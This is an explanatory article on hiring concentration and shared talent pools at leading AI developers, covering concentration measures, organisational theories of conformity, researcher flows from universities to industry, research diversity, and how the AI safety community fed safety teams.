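# Hiring concentration and shared talent pools across leading AI developers

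## What hiring concentration is and how it could matter

Hiring concentration is the degree to which hires come from few sources or go to few employers. Economists and sociologists study it because workers take knowledge, habits and contacts from one workplace to the next. In artificial intelligence, the subject centres on the leading developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes Grok.

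These companies draw on a shared talent pool, a group of workers whom several competitors recruit and who move between those competitors. Many of the workers also belong to the same credential networks, meaning that they studied at the same universities, had the same doctoral supervisors, held the same fellowships or worked for the same earlier employers. If people with similar training at several companies decide how to test models and when to release them, a good safety practice could spread quickly. A mistaken assumption could spread just as quickly, and there might be nobody inclined to question it. It is fairly easy to find out where staff come from, but much harder to find out whether their backgrounds change what the companies do.

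### Three meanings of concentration

People who worry about concentrated hiring may mean any of three things. A company may hire many graduates of a few universities. It may hire many people from a few employers, regardless of what or where they studied. Or a field's workers may be concentrated at a few companies, regardless of where they started. These situations often occur together, but they don't have to.

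| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hires in one year | 100 | 100 |
| Hires from its three most common universities | 70 | 15 |
| Hires from its three most common previous employers | 12 | 65 |

A company can have high university concentration and low employer concentration, or the reverse. Company P, for example, hires mostly graduates of three well-known departments, but they come to it from jobs at many different banks, start-ups and hospitals. Company Q hires most of its engineers from three rivals, which had recruited them from universities around the world.

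The table doesn't measure gathering, because gathering depends on the whole labour market. If 4,000 people in the field changed jobs that year, P and Q together hired 5% of them. If only 250 did, the two companies hired 80%, but the figures in the table would be the same in either case.

A critic's concern depends on which of these they mean. Many ideas that people form as doctoral students would reach P, while working practices from rival companies would reach Q. Gathering raises a different worry, that managers at a few companies direct most of the people who understand the technology, leaving few to work for universities or governments.

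### Measures and their traps

The simplest measure is the share of hires who come from the top sources. P's top three universities account for 70% of its hires. The result depends on how many sources count as "top", and on whether a person with degrees from two universities is counted under the first, the last or both. It also depends on the size of the sources. If three universities train 60% of the field's doctoral graduates, a company that hired doctoral graduates at random would take about 60% of them from those three.

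The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, doesn't require choosing a cut-off. For n companies that hire x₁, x₂ … xₙ people, it is the sum of the absolute differences between every ordered pair of companies, divided by 2n² times the average number of hires. It is 0 when all companies hire equally and approaches 1 when a single company among many hires everyone. For example, if four companies hire 10, 10, 10 and 70 people, the average is 25 and the differences add up to 360, so the coefficient is 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45. Including four more companies that hired nobody raises it to 0.725, even though the first four companies' hires are unchanged. Readers therefore need to know which companies the analyst counted to interpret a Gini coefficient.

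In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from about 535 million employment records and traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as AI mobility if the title or description of the job the worker left matched a list of AI keywords. Among companies that received at least one such worker in a year, arrivals became more concentrated. Between 2010 and 2022, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785, and the share of arrivals going to the top tenth of companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%.

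That is a large rise, but AI hiring was still less concentrated than hiring in general. For moves out of non-AI jobs, the Gini coefficient stayed near 0.885 and the top tenth's share near 83% throughout. Part of the rise may be a statistical effect of the field's growth, because in a small field many of the companies that hire at all hire only one or two people, and so appear to hire equally.

Li and colleagues also estimated how well past hiring predicts future hiring. In their model, a company's chance of attracting the next worker grows with its accumulated hires raised to some power, and a power of 1 would make that chance proportional to past hires. For AI work in the United States the estimate was 1.046, so a company with ten times as many past hires as another would attract about eleven times as many new workers. For non-AI work it was 0.965, or about nine times as many. The difference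 is real but modest, and it does not show that past hiring causes later hiring, since a company with better pay or more computers would attract people in both periods. Core positions were also less stable in AI, where 72.6% of the companies at the core of the American network kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the non-AI network.

These results are only loosely relevant to the leading AI developers. The data end in 2022, and the keyword list is broad. The ten most central American companies included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors alongside Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The results also cover moves between companies, so they don't show anything about universities. Highly connected companies tended to have partners with few connections of their own, but this doesn't rule out a few top companies trading staff among themselves. The calculation gave a partner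 that supplied one worker the same weight as a partner that supplied fifty, so heavy movement of senior researchers among a few companies could go undetected.

Other measures follow people after a company has hired them. The retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work at the company after a set time, usually two years. If a company hired 200 people in 2023 and 160 were still there two years after joining, its two-year retention rate is 80%. (The "core retention" that Li and colleagues report is about whether companies keep their rank.) Retention rates always lag, since nobody can compute a two-year rate for last year's recruits. They also do not distinguish between researchers who resigned on principle, left for higher pay or were dismissed.

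The arrivals-to-departures ratio divides the number of people who join a company by the number who leave in the same period. If two companies with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year, and one hires 300 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 3 and 1, even though staff were equally likely to leave either company. A high ratio is mostly a sign of growth and weak evidence that people like working at the company.

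The ratio of moves between two companies is probably the most quotable measure, and it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose company A has 2,000 engineers and company B has 500. In one year, 40 engineers move from A to B and 5 move from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1, but 2% of A's engineers moved and 1% of B's did, so an engineer at A was only twice as likely to switch as an engineer at B. The remaining factor of four comes from A having four times as many engineers.

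Even the 2 to 1 ratio may be no evidence of which company engineers prefer. Suppose B filled 200 engineering jobs that year and A filled 100. If engineers had no preference, the expected number of moves in each direction would be proportional to the number of engineers at the company they left times the number of jobs filled at the company they joined. That is 2,000 × 200 for A to B and 500 × 100 for B to A, or 8 to 1, the same as the headline ratio. The headline ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. It would have been 13 to 1 if 3 engineers had gone from B to A instead of 5, and about 6 to 1 if 7 had.

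### Shared training and professional norms

If the measures show that several companies hire the same sort of people, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 1983, reprinted 2000) offers one explanation of why those companies might behave alike. It describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more similar, even as the people who run them try to change them. Coercive isomorphism is conformity under pressure from a body on which the organisation depends, such as a government. Mimetic isomorphism is copying, which is most tempting when nobody knows what works. Normative isomorphism is conformity that comes from the professions, and it is the process that concerns hiring.

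People who want to enter a field tend to take similar degrees, where they learn what counts as competent work. Professional networks and conferences maintain those shared standards after graduation. Employers then filter applicants by the same credentials and hire from one another, so people with similar outlooks end up in similar posts at rival organisations. When a new problem arises, they tend to choose the same solution because it is what a competent professional would do. This can happen without a regulator requiring it or companies copying one another.

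The three processes are hard to separate in practice. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes what the two sociologists observed at WNET, New York's public television station, in the Reagan years. The government had slashed the station's funding, which gave its managers a reason not to upset critics in Washington. Consultants, who carried a few organisational models from client to client, recommended a more top-down structure. The industry was also professionalising, and its employees were moving between companies. WNET ended up looking like other broadcasters, but it is impossible to tell from that outcome alone how much each process contributed.

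If normative isomorphism operates among AI developers, pairs of companies whose staff share more training should be more alike in how they review research or what they test before a release, even on matters that no law covers. Many other factors would also produce this likeness. The companies face many of the same laws and customers, can read each other's published policies, and build similar systems that fail in similar ways. Five companies also make only ten pairs, too few for much statistical confidence. The most useful evidence would come from a company that faces the same rules and reads the same documents but recruits elsewhere. If it behaved like the rest, shared training would not be needed to explain the likeness.

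### Attraction, selection and attrition

Normative isomorphism concerns likeness between companies, whereas the psychologist Benjamin Schneider studied what happens inside one. *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover* (Schneider, 1983), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, summarised his theory. He restated it in 1987, and it became a standard reference in research on how people fit their workplaces. In this theory, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks those who seem to suit it (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The people who remain then define the organisation for the next applicants.

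Small differences in who joins and who leaves can add up to a large change in a company's mix of views, even if no manager sets out to exclude anyone. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 60 think that AI progress should go as fast as possible and 40 do not. Each year 10% of the first group and 20% of the second leave, and the company replaces them with recruits of whom 70% belong to the first group. After a year the first group numbers about 64. If nothing else changes, it eventually settles at about 82, well above its 70% share of recruits, because its members leave at a lower rate.

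Schneider thought the cycle could lead an organisation into a narrow niche and eventually into decay. To prevent this, he proposed attracting, selecting and keeping newcomers who do not subscribe to the organisation's norms and who push it to change. He also held that an organisation's goals, technology and structure are best seen as results of who works there. If he is right, rewriting a company's safety rules would have less effect than hoped while the same sort of people apply them.

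Soon after, Bretz, Ash and Dreher linked the theory to university recruiting in *Do People Make the Place?* (1988). They pointed out that employers who return to the same universities and use the same tests and cut-off scores narrow the range of people they are likely to hire. Their own experiment gave the theory little support. Students near graduation watched recorded interviews with two fictional organisations, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and then accepted a job at one of them. Of the fourteen personality needs the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between students who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

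Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied real applicants rather than students choosing between fictional employers. He compared the values of 621 people who applied to nine British utility companies with those of people seeking similar work at the same time, the employees they might join and the senior managers. Applicants fit the type of work, but once he controlled for that, he found no significant fit with the particular company. This is a serious problem for the attraction step, at least in utilities, where applicants may know little about how the companies differ. Leading AI developers are far more distinct from one another in public, so the result may not apply to them.

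The evidence on whether workforces become uniform is more favourable but still mixed. One of the earlier studies that Billsberry reviewed, by Jackson and colleagues, covered 939 executives in 93 management teams at American banks. It found that executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave, but the differences were in age, education and experience, not values. A much larger study, of 12,739 managers in 142 organisations, found that managers' personality profiles differed from one organisation to another. A study of 87 managers who each ran a separate branch of a bookselling chain found no link between length of service and similarity of personality, perhaps because the managers seldom met.

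If the cycle operates at an AI developer, recruits should resemble current staff more than they resemble other people who do the same kind of work, leavers should differ from stayers in their views, and the range of views should narrow over time. A survey that finds agreement among staff is not enough to show that the cycle is operating, because agreement has other sources. People who choose to work on AI safety may hold similar views wherever they apply, which is the alternative that Billsberry's result suggests. Staff may also change their minds after they arrive. In one college study from his review, students from conservative homes adopted liberal attitudes to win acceptance from their classmates. A public event may also change everyone's views at once. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what people thought when they joined and when they left, and companies have little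 reason to publish that.

The cycle can also make companies less alike. If cautious researchers leave one developer and gather at another, each becomes more uniform internally while the two grow further apart. Normative isomorphism predicts that the two would become more alike.

### Learning by hiring

Some knowledge is hard to write down. An engineer may know which of twenty plausible approaches tends to fail without ever having documented it. A company that wants such knowledge can hire the engineer. *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan in the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Song, 2000) describes how the knowledge spreads. The engineer keeps using approaches familiar from the previous job. These are new to the company, so what is routine work for the engineer is exploration for the new employer. Colleagues then take up the approaches through joint projects and mentoring.

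To test this, Song searched by name for inventors who had filed semiconductor patents first in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. He found 78 probable matches and, after removing doubtful cases, kept 28 engineers, with 72 patents from before their moves and 82 from after. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so Song compared the patents the engineers cited after moving with control patents of similar date and technology that they had not cited, and checked which set more often belonged to the former employer. He needed the controls because an engineer in a narrow speciality would cite the main American firms in any case. He found that the engineers did build on their former employers' knowledge.

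Hiring does not always have this effect. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. It found that knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less bound to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. If the same holds for AI developers, rivals that train very similar models should learn relatively little about their core business from each other's staff, and more about areas where one of them has barely begun. At a young company, those areas could well include safety testing. This is conjecture, since the study used patent data, which records inventions and not working practices, but it is a reason to look for effects at newer companies first.

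Companies' market values offer indirect evidence. Li and colleagues scored each company's centrality in the AI hiring network and found that a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year, after controlling for the number of AI workers and other company characteristics. Companies whose centrality rose sharply also gained value relative to companies matched on past performance. Earlier access to experienced people would explain this, but so would good prospects that attract both investors and engineers, which the matching cannot fully rule out.

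If hiring carries practices between developers, a practice that one developer uses should appear at another soon after the person who ran it arrives, with the same peculiar details, and should not appear at a similar company that hired nobody from there. Even this pattern would have other possible explanations. The hiring company may have chosen the practice first and then recruited someone to carry it out. Song notes that companies trying to catch up tend to hire experienced engineers when they already intend to enter a new area. The practice may also have been public all along, or the knowledge may have travelled through friendships. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that semiconductor firms which lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. The losing firms had hired nobody in those moves, so contact between former colleagues is the likelier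 channel. A job advertisement that described a safety practice, posted before the new employee arrived, would suggest that the company had decided to adopt it without them.

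## From university departments to company laboratories, 2012–2019

The first company laboratories for deep learning look like a case of learning by hiring. In deep learning, layers of artificial neurons learn patterns from large amounts of data, and in 2012 only a few university groups had much experience of making it work. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, by a wide margin. They published their method, so any company could have copied it from the paper, but several chose to hire the researchers as well.

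### Who staffed the first laboratories

In March 2013 Google bought a start-up that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded in 2012 (University of Toronto, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, 2013). That December Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun of New York University (NYU) to direct a new AI laboratory. LeCun wrote in his announcement that he would stay at NYU part-time and keep teaching there (reproduced in Drobnis, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, 2013). He already knew Hinton well from a postdoctoral post at Toronto (Facebook AI, *Yann LeCun*), which he spent in Hinton's group in the late 1980s before going to Bell Laboratories and then NYU.

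Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI recruited former students of the same few professors. Google had started Google Brain in 2011 with Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and Sutskever left Google to become its research director.

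| Researcher | Trained with | Company laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Krizhevsky | Hinton, Toronto | Google |
| Ilya Sutskever | Hinton, Toronto | Google, then OpenAI |
| Volodymyr Mnih | Hinton, Toronto | DeepMind |
| Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | LeCun, NYU, then Hinton's laboratory | Google, then Facebook |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | LeCun, NYU | DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | LeCun and Rob Fergus, NYU | OpenAI |
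| Andrej Karpathy | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | OpenAI |
| John Schulman | Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley | OpenAI |

Some of these connections go back another generation. Abbeel, for example, had been Ng's doctoral student at Stanford. According to the press report *Facebook hires NYU deep learning expert to run its new AI lab* (2013), Ranzato had worked in both LeCun's and Hinton's groups and then at Google before Facebook announced LeCun's appointment.

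These famous careers don't show what share of any laboratory's staff came from these groups. A company that wanted deep learning specialists in 2013 had few other places to find them, which makes the overlap less surprising.

Professors were a small share of the people who moved. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises research that counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year. The same research found that after these departures, students at the affected universities started fewer and weaker AI companies. Most of the people who moved were much younger than the professors, and tracking them takes a larger dataset.

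### What payroll records show

Publication databases lose track of people who stop publishing, and many researchers publish much less once they join a company. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking papers to US Census Bureau employment records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. For each author, they searched for people with the same name who lived within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. This often produced several candidates. They separately matched the institution to the Bureau's register of employers, then kept the candidate whose payroll record showed a job there within two years of the paper's publication.

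The researchers found a match for 63% of author-paper pairs, and for at least one author on 81% of papers. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field that person published in most was AI or one of six related fields, including machine learning and computer vision but also mathematical optimisation and data science. That gave them 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer other than universities, colleges, business schools and computer-training schools, so it includes hospitals and banks. People count as researchers from their first paper onwards, so a doctoral student who publishes one paper and then writes software for an insurance company would count as an AI researcher in industry. This probably helps explain why industry's share of AI papers rose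 only from 27% to 32%, much less than its share of researchers. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

The number of AI researchers in academia more than tripled between the first and last periods in the study, from about 3,800 to 12,000. The number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500.

Pay diverged most at the top. In 2001, an AI researcher in industry needed to earn about $595,000 a year to be in the top 1%; by 2021 the figure was $1.94 million, both in 2015 dollars. The equivalent figures for universities were $301,000 and $392,000. The gap grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million, a fivefold increase, whereas for scientists in all fields it grew by 75%. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised stock options.

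Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, though individual professors did not necessarily take such a cut. Akcigit and colleagues think the average fell because the field's growth brought in more doctoral students and adjunct teachers, who earn less. Average university pay for scientists in all fields barely changed.

The share of university researchers who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older colleagues. About 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years. Some researchers, like LeCun, worked in both universities and industry. In 2017–2021, 11.5% of university AI researchers held a second job outside academia, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. The real figures are likely higher because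 the records exclude consulting income.

After 2017, researchers under 40 moved more often to incumbents, which Akcigit and colleagues define as companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moving to all other companies stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which large companies had.

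Part of this rise may come from Google changing categories. Counting from its founding in 1998, Google turned 20 in 2018. A steady flow of researchers to Google could have been counted as "other" before about that time and "incumbent" after it, and the "other" rate would have stayed flat if more researchers were joining other young companies. Facebook, founded in 2004, would not count as an incumbent in any year of the study, and neither would OpenAI. The result is decent evidence that young researchers were going to big, established companies, but it is weaker evidence about the leading AI developers than it first appears.

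### Sex, age and country of birth

The researchers who went to industry differed from the field as a whole. The median age of AI researchers fell from 39 to 37 in industry, while it stayed at 42 in universities. Among the best-paid tenth of industry researchers, it fell from 44 to 41.

Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Among the best-paid tenth, women's share rose from 8% to 18% in universities and from 11% to 12% in industry. Women in industry earned 73% as much as men on average in 2001–2010 and 72% in 2011–2021, while in universities the ratio rose from 79% to 83%.

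The US-born share of industry's AI researchers fell by 5.5 percentage points between the same two decades, to about 45%. The China-born share rose by 3.8 points to about 19%, and the India-born share rose by 2 points to about 10%. Industry still employed about 4,300 more US-born AI researchers in the second decade than in the first, because its total number of AI researchers grew from roughly 7,500 to 18,000. The white share fell from 63% to 56%, and the Asian share rose from 33% to 40%.

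The workforce became more diverse by country of birth while it became more concentrated in industry. None of these figures separates the leading AI developers from the thousands of other employers in the data.

### How companies chose recruits

A second dataset does separate out some of the large technology companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched about 150,000 computer science conference authors to their online professional profiles. Three years after finishing their doctorates, about 5% of the class of 2005 worked at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, and 26% held tenure-track university posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship. For the class of 2020, the figures were about 11% and 15%. The shift was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments.

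Each AI conference paper that a student published before finishing a doctorate was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at one of the six companies, or about 9% more than average. Papers in other areas of computer science predicted a university job instead. The link between AI papers and company jobs could exist because students who want to work at Google choose to write AI papers, so Miserocchi and colleagues looked for cases where publication depended on chance.

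Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes both accepted and rejected submissions public along with the referees' scores, which let the researchers compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers. Referees often disagree about middling papers. When another leading AI conference had two sets of reviewers judge the same submissions in 2014, the second set rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. Among people not already at the six companies, acceptance at ICLR raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

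This is good evidence that large companies used a few conferences as a filter, which is the kind of shared credential DiMaggio and Powell described. But the evidence depends on the comparison accounting for everything else that made accepted authors more employable, and referees' scores can't fully do that. It also doesn't show that people who pass the filter think alike about anything beyond what makes a good conference paper.

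Acceptance also affected male and female students differently. It led to more jobs at the six companies for men but had no effect on their tenure-track posts, while for women it led to more tenure-track posts but had no effect on jobs at the companies. The data can't show whether the companies made women fewer offers or women declined more of them, but either would help to explain why women's share rose so slowly in industry.

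### What researchers produced after they moved

People who leave universities may differ from people who stay, so Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another in the same period. They matched people by age, field and year of moving, and followed them for three years after the move.

By the third year, those who had gone to industry were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than if they had followed the same path as the university movers, and they were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They were producing 530% more patents and were 6 percentage points more likely to have one. Their earnings were 63% higher, compared with 23% higher for scientists in all fields who made the same kind of move.

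Before moving, these researchers averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year. The 530% increase in patents therefore amounts to about 0.3 more a year, or one every three years, while the loss is more than one paper a year. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about twice as many patents to about 18 times as many. The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, with an interval from 57% to 71%.

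Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. Five years after moving, researchers at the six companies were publishing 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimated that, as a result, about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year were missing from the public record. They were cautious about that total because researchers who joined the companies had been publishing more and more beforehand. If those researchers had increased their output to get hired, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

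With fewer papers published, outsiders could read and check less of the work. Research itself did not necessarily decline, because a company can keep a result secret, build it into a product or patent it.

The quality of the researchers who moved is harder to assess. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues measured flows between universities and industry. Researchers who worked on deep learning or had more influential papers were more likely to switch, according to the summary by Färber and Tampakis in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023). Miserocchi and colleagues add that the researchers who switched in that study gained citations only temporarily. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two new co-authors used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and found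 that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite a model estimate from the 2025 study that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both seniority and citations, and the ratio is so large partly because few of those veterans move at all.

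The fall in novelty fits the worry that companies turn exploratory scientists into product developers, but it could also reflect when companies hire. They tend to recruit people soon after their best work, and most people's next papers would be less remarkable wherever they worked. A convincing test would compare researchers who moved with equally successful ones who stayed in universities.

The evidence on influence is also mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that after researchers joined the six companies, they produced more AI papers in the top tenth by citations but fewer such papers in other areas. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with a company author received significantly more citations than purely academic ones. This gap could exist even if each researcher's influence fell after moving, because companies were recruiting people who were already well above average.

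### Whether company research covers fewer topics

If the same sort of people gathered at a few companies, those companies might study a narrower range of questions. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for such narrowing in the abstracts of AI papers posted online up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to group words that often appeared in the same abstracts into 750 topics, such as medical scans or online advertising. After removing generic and unclear topics, they described each paper as a mixture of the rest.

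They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly the papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, which gives a higher number when research is more concentrated. Weitzman diversity ignores the shares and measures how different the topics are from each other, treating two topics as far apart if they seldom appear in the same paper. The Rao–Stirling index combines the two. It takes every pair of different topics, multiplies their shares by each other and by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

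D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

In this formula, pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Three imaginary collections of papers, each with only two topics, show how the measures differ. The Rao–Stirling column counts each pair in both orders.

| Collection | Distance | Sum of squared shares | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% object recognition, 50% face recognition | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
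| 50% object recognition, 50% theorem proving | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 95% object recognition, 5% theorem proving | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The first and second collections have the same balance score, although the first is entirely about recognising things in images. The second and third have the same Weitzman diversity, although hardly anyone in the third works on theorem proving. The first and third have similarly low scores on the Rao–Stirling index, for different reasons.

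As measured by balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, AI research as a whole became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying around 2017. So the range of topics was growing during the first years of corporate hiring. Klinger and colleagues also repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, some samples from papers with a company author and others from papers without one. The company samples were less diverse on all three of the study's measures, however the researchers calculated them.

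The difference was less certain when they compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. They estimated the effect of being a company on diversity in 2018–2020, allowing for the number of papers. Of 18 versions of this estimate, 15 were negative, but only 5 were more than twice their standard error.

In the same analysis, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, which suggests that companies alone are not to blame. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking means little. Still, these universities are among those that wrote the most papers with companies, and Stanford and Berkeley trained several of the researchers the first laboratories hired.

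### Hiring, commercial aims or computing power

Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim to know why company research was narrower, but the topics suggest some reasons. Companies were more likely than universities to write about advertising, recommendation systems and the efficient use of graphics chips, and less likely to write about medical scans, epidemics or law and ethics. Commercial aims are the obvious explanation for the advertising papers. A company that owns large computing centres has good reason to study chips, and would probably do so whichever universities its staff had attended.

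Hiring more plausibly explains the companies' preference for deep learning over older methods, since they had deliberately recruited deep learning specialists. But access to computing power could also explain it. Färber and Tampakis describe an argument by Ahmed and Wahed that large companies and the elite universities they work with have pulled ahead of less wealthy universities because modern AI needs expensive computers. This "compute divide" would also explain why Stanford looked more like Google than like a smaller university. A third possibility is that companies influence research through benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare systems. Ahmed told MIT Sloan that if industry's benchmarks become dominant, university researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead. That could narrow research even at a university that had never lost anyone to a company.

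If hiring causes the narrowness, recruits should already work on the companies' favoured topics before they join, whereas if commercial aims cause it, their topics should change afterwards. The closest evidence, from Miserocchi and colleagues, gives some support to both explanations. Future recruits to the six companies were increasing their AI output faster than others before they moved, which suggests selection or preparation for a company job. After the move, their AI papers fell by 46% and their other computer science papers by 65%, so AI made up more of what they still published, which suggests that the new employer also mattered. However, AI is a very broad topic, so a shift towards it is weak evidence about the range of questions researchers study within it.

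Studying researchers who hold both a university and a company post could help separate the effects of a company's commercial aims from those of its resources. Yue (2023), who studies these researchers, points out that a company may steer a scientist towards applied problems that benefit the company, while also providing data, engineers and money that the scientist could not get elsewhere. The steering would tend to narrow a researcher's work, but the resources could broaden it.

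## How safety teams recruited through one community, 2014–2022

In 2014, machine learning researchers could get company jobs by publishing conference papers, but people who wanted to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe had no comparable credential. Hardly any universities taught the subject, and most academics treated it as fringe. The people who took it seriously met through books, blogs and personal introductions, so many of the obvious candidates already knew one another when AI companies began hiring safety researchers.

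### A small field with few donors

Much of the early interest in AI safety came from two overlapping circles. One formed around LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher in California, started in 2009 for essays on how to reason well. The other was effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that grew up around the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and ranks causes by expected benefit. Nick Bostrom, also at Oxford, gave both circles a common text in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal at their expense.

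Effective altruists compare causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on them, so the small size of the AI safety field was a reason to join it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity founded in Oxford in 2011, made this argument to students and young professionals. Even in 2022, it estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked directly on the problem.

The money also came from few sources. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, dedicated billions of dollars to the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, according to 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes safety research as a "one-donor field" until about 2023, when government money overtook philanthropy. This is slightly exaggerated, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gave large sums, as did the cryptocurrency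 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, though both moved in the same circles.

Funders and company staff sometimes had close personal ties. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. These ties aren't evidence that anyone got a job through friendship.

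Some early safety researchers had ordinary machine learning careers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out practical research questions for the field, had six authors at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One was Abbeel's former student John Schulman. The community was a major source of safety staff, but nobody has published a count showing what share of any company's safety staff came from it in these years.

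### From reading to a job

On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who has studied the community, described how people usually joined it. Most newcomers had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They started by reading blogs and moved on to *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books and Ord's *The Precipice*. Students formed campus groups, and Ahmed thought one of the main attractions was being able to discuss these ideas without stigma.

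The forums served some of the purposes that journals serve in other fields. Someone without a degree in AI could post an argument on LessWrong and get an answer from an established researcher. The posts didn't go through peer review, and members built on one another's work quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. A good post could also get an unknown student noticed by people who would later choose trainees and staff.

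80,000 Hours helped readers turn their interest in AI safety into job applications. It published career advice and ran a job board sorted by cause, which, by Ahmed's account, came to include openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. A company whose vacancies appeared there reached people who already accepted much of the case for safety work. In Schneider's terms, much of the attraction happened before any company selected anyone. The work also attracted people more than any particular employer did, which is close to what Billsberry found among applicants to British utilities.

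People can't learn to run experiments on large models just by reading, and few universities had anyone to supervise such work, so donors paid for training. Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in AI in 2018. MATS, a fellowship that started in late 2021, paired people new to the field with established researchers. The mentor could then recommend the trainee to an employer, and might work for one.

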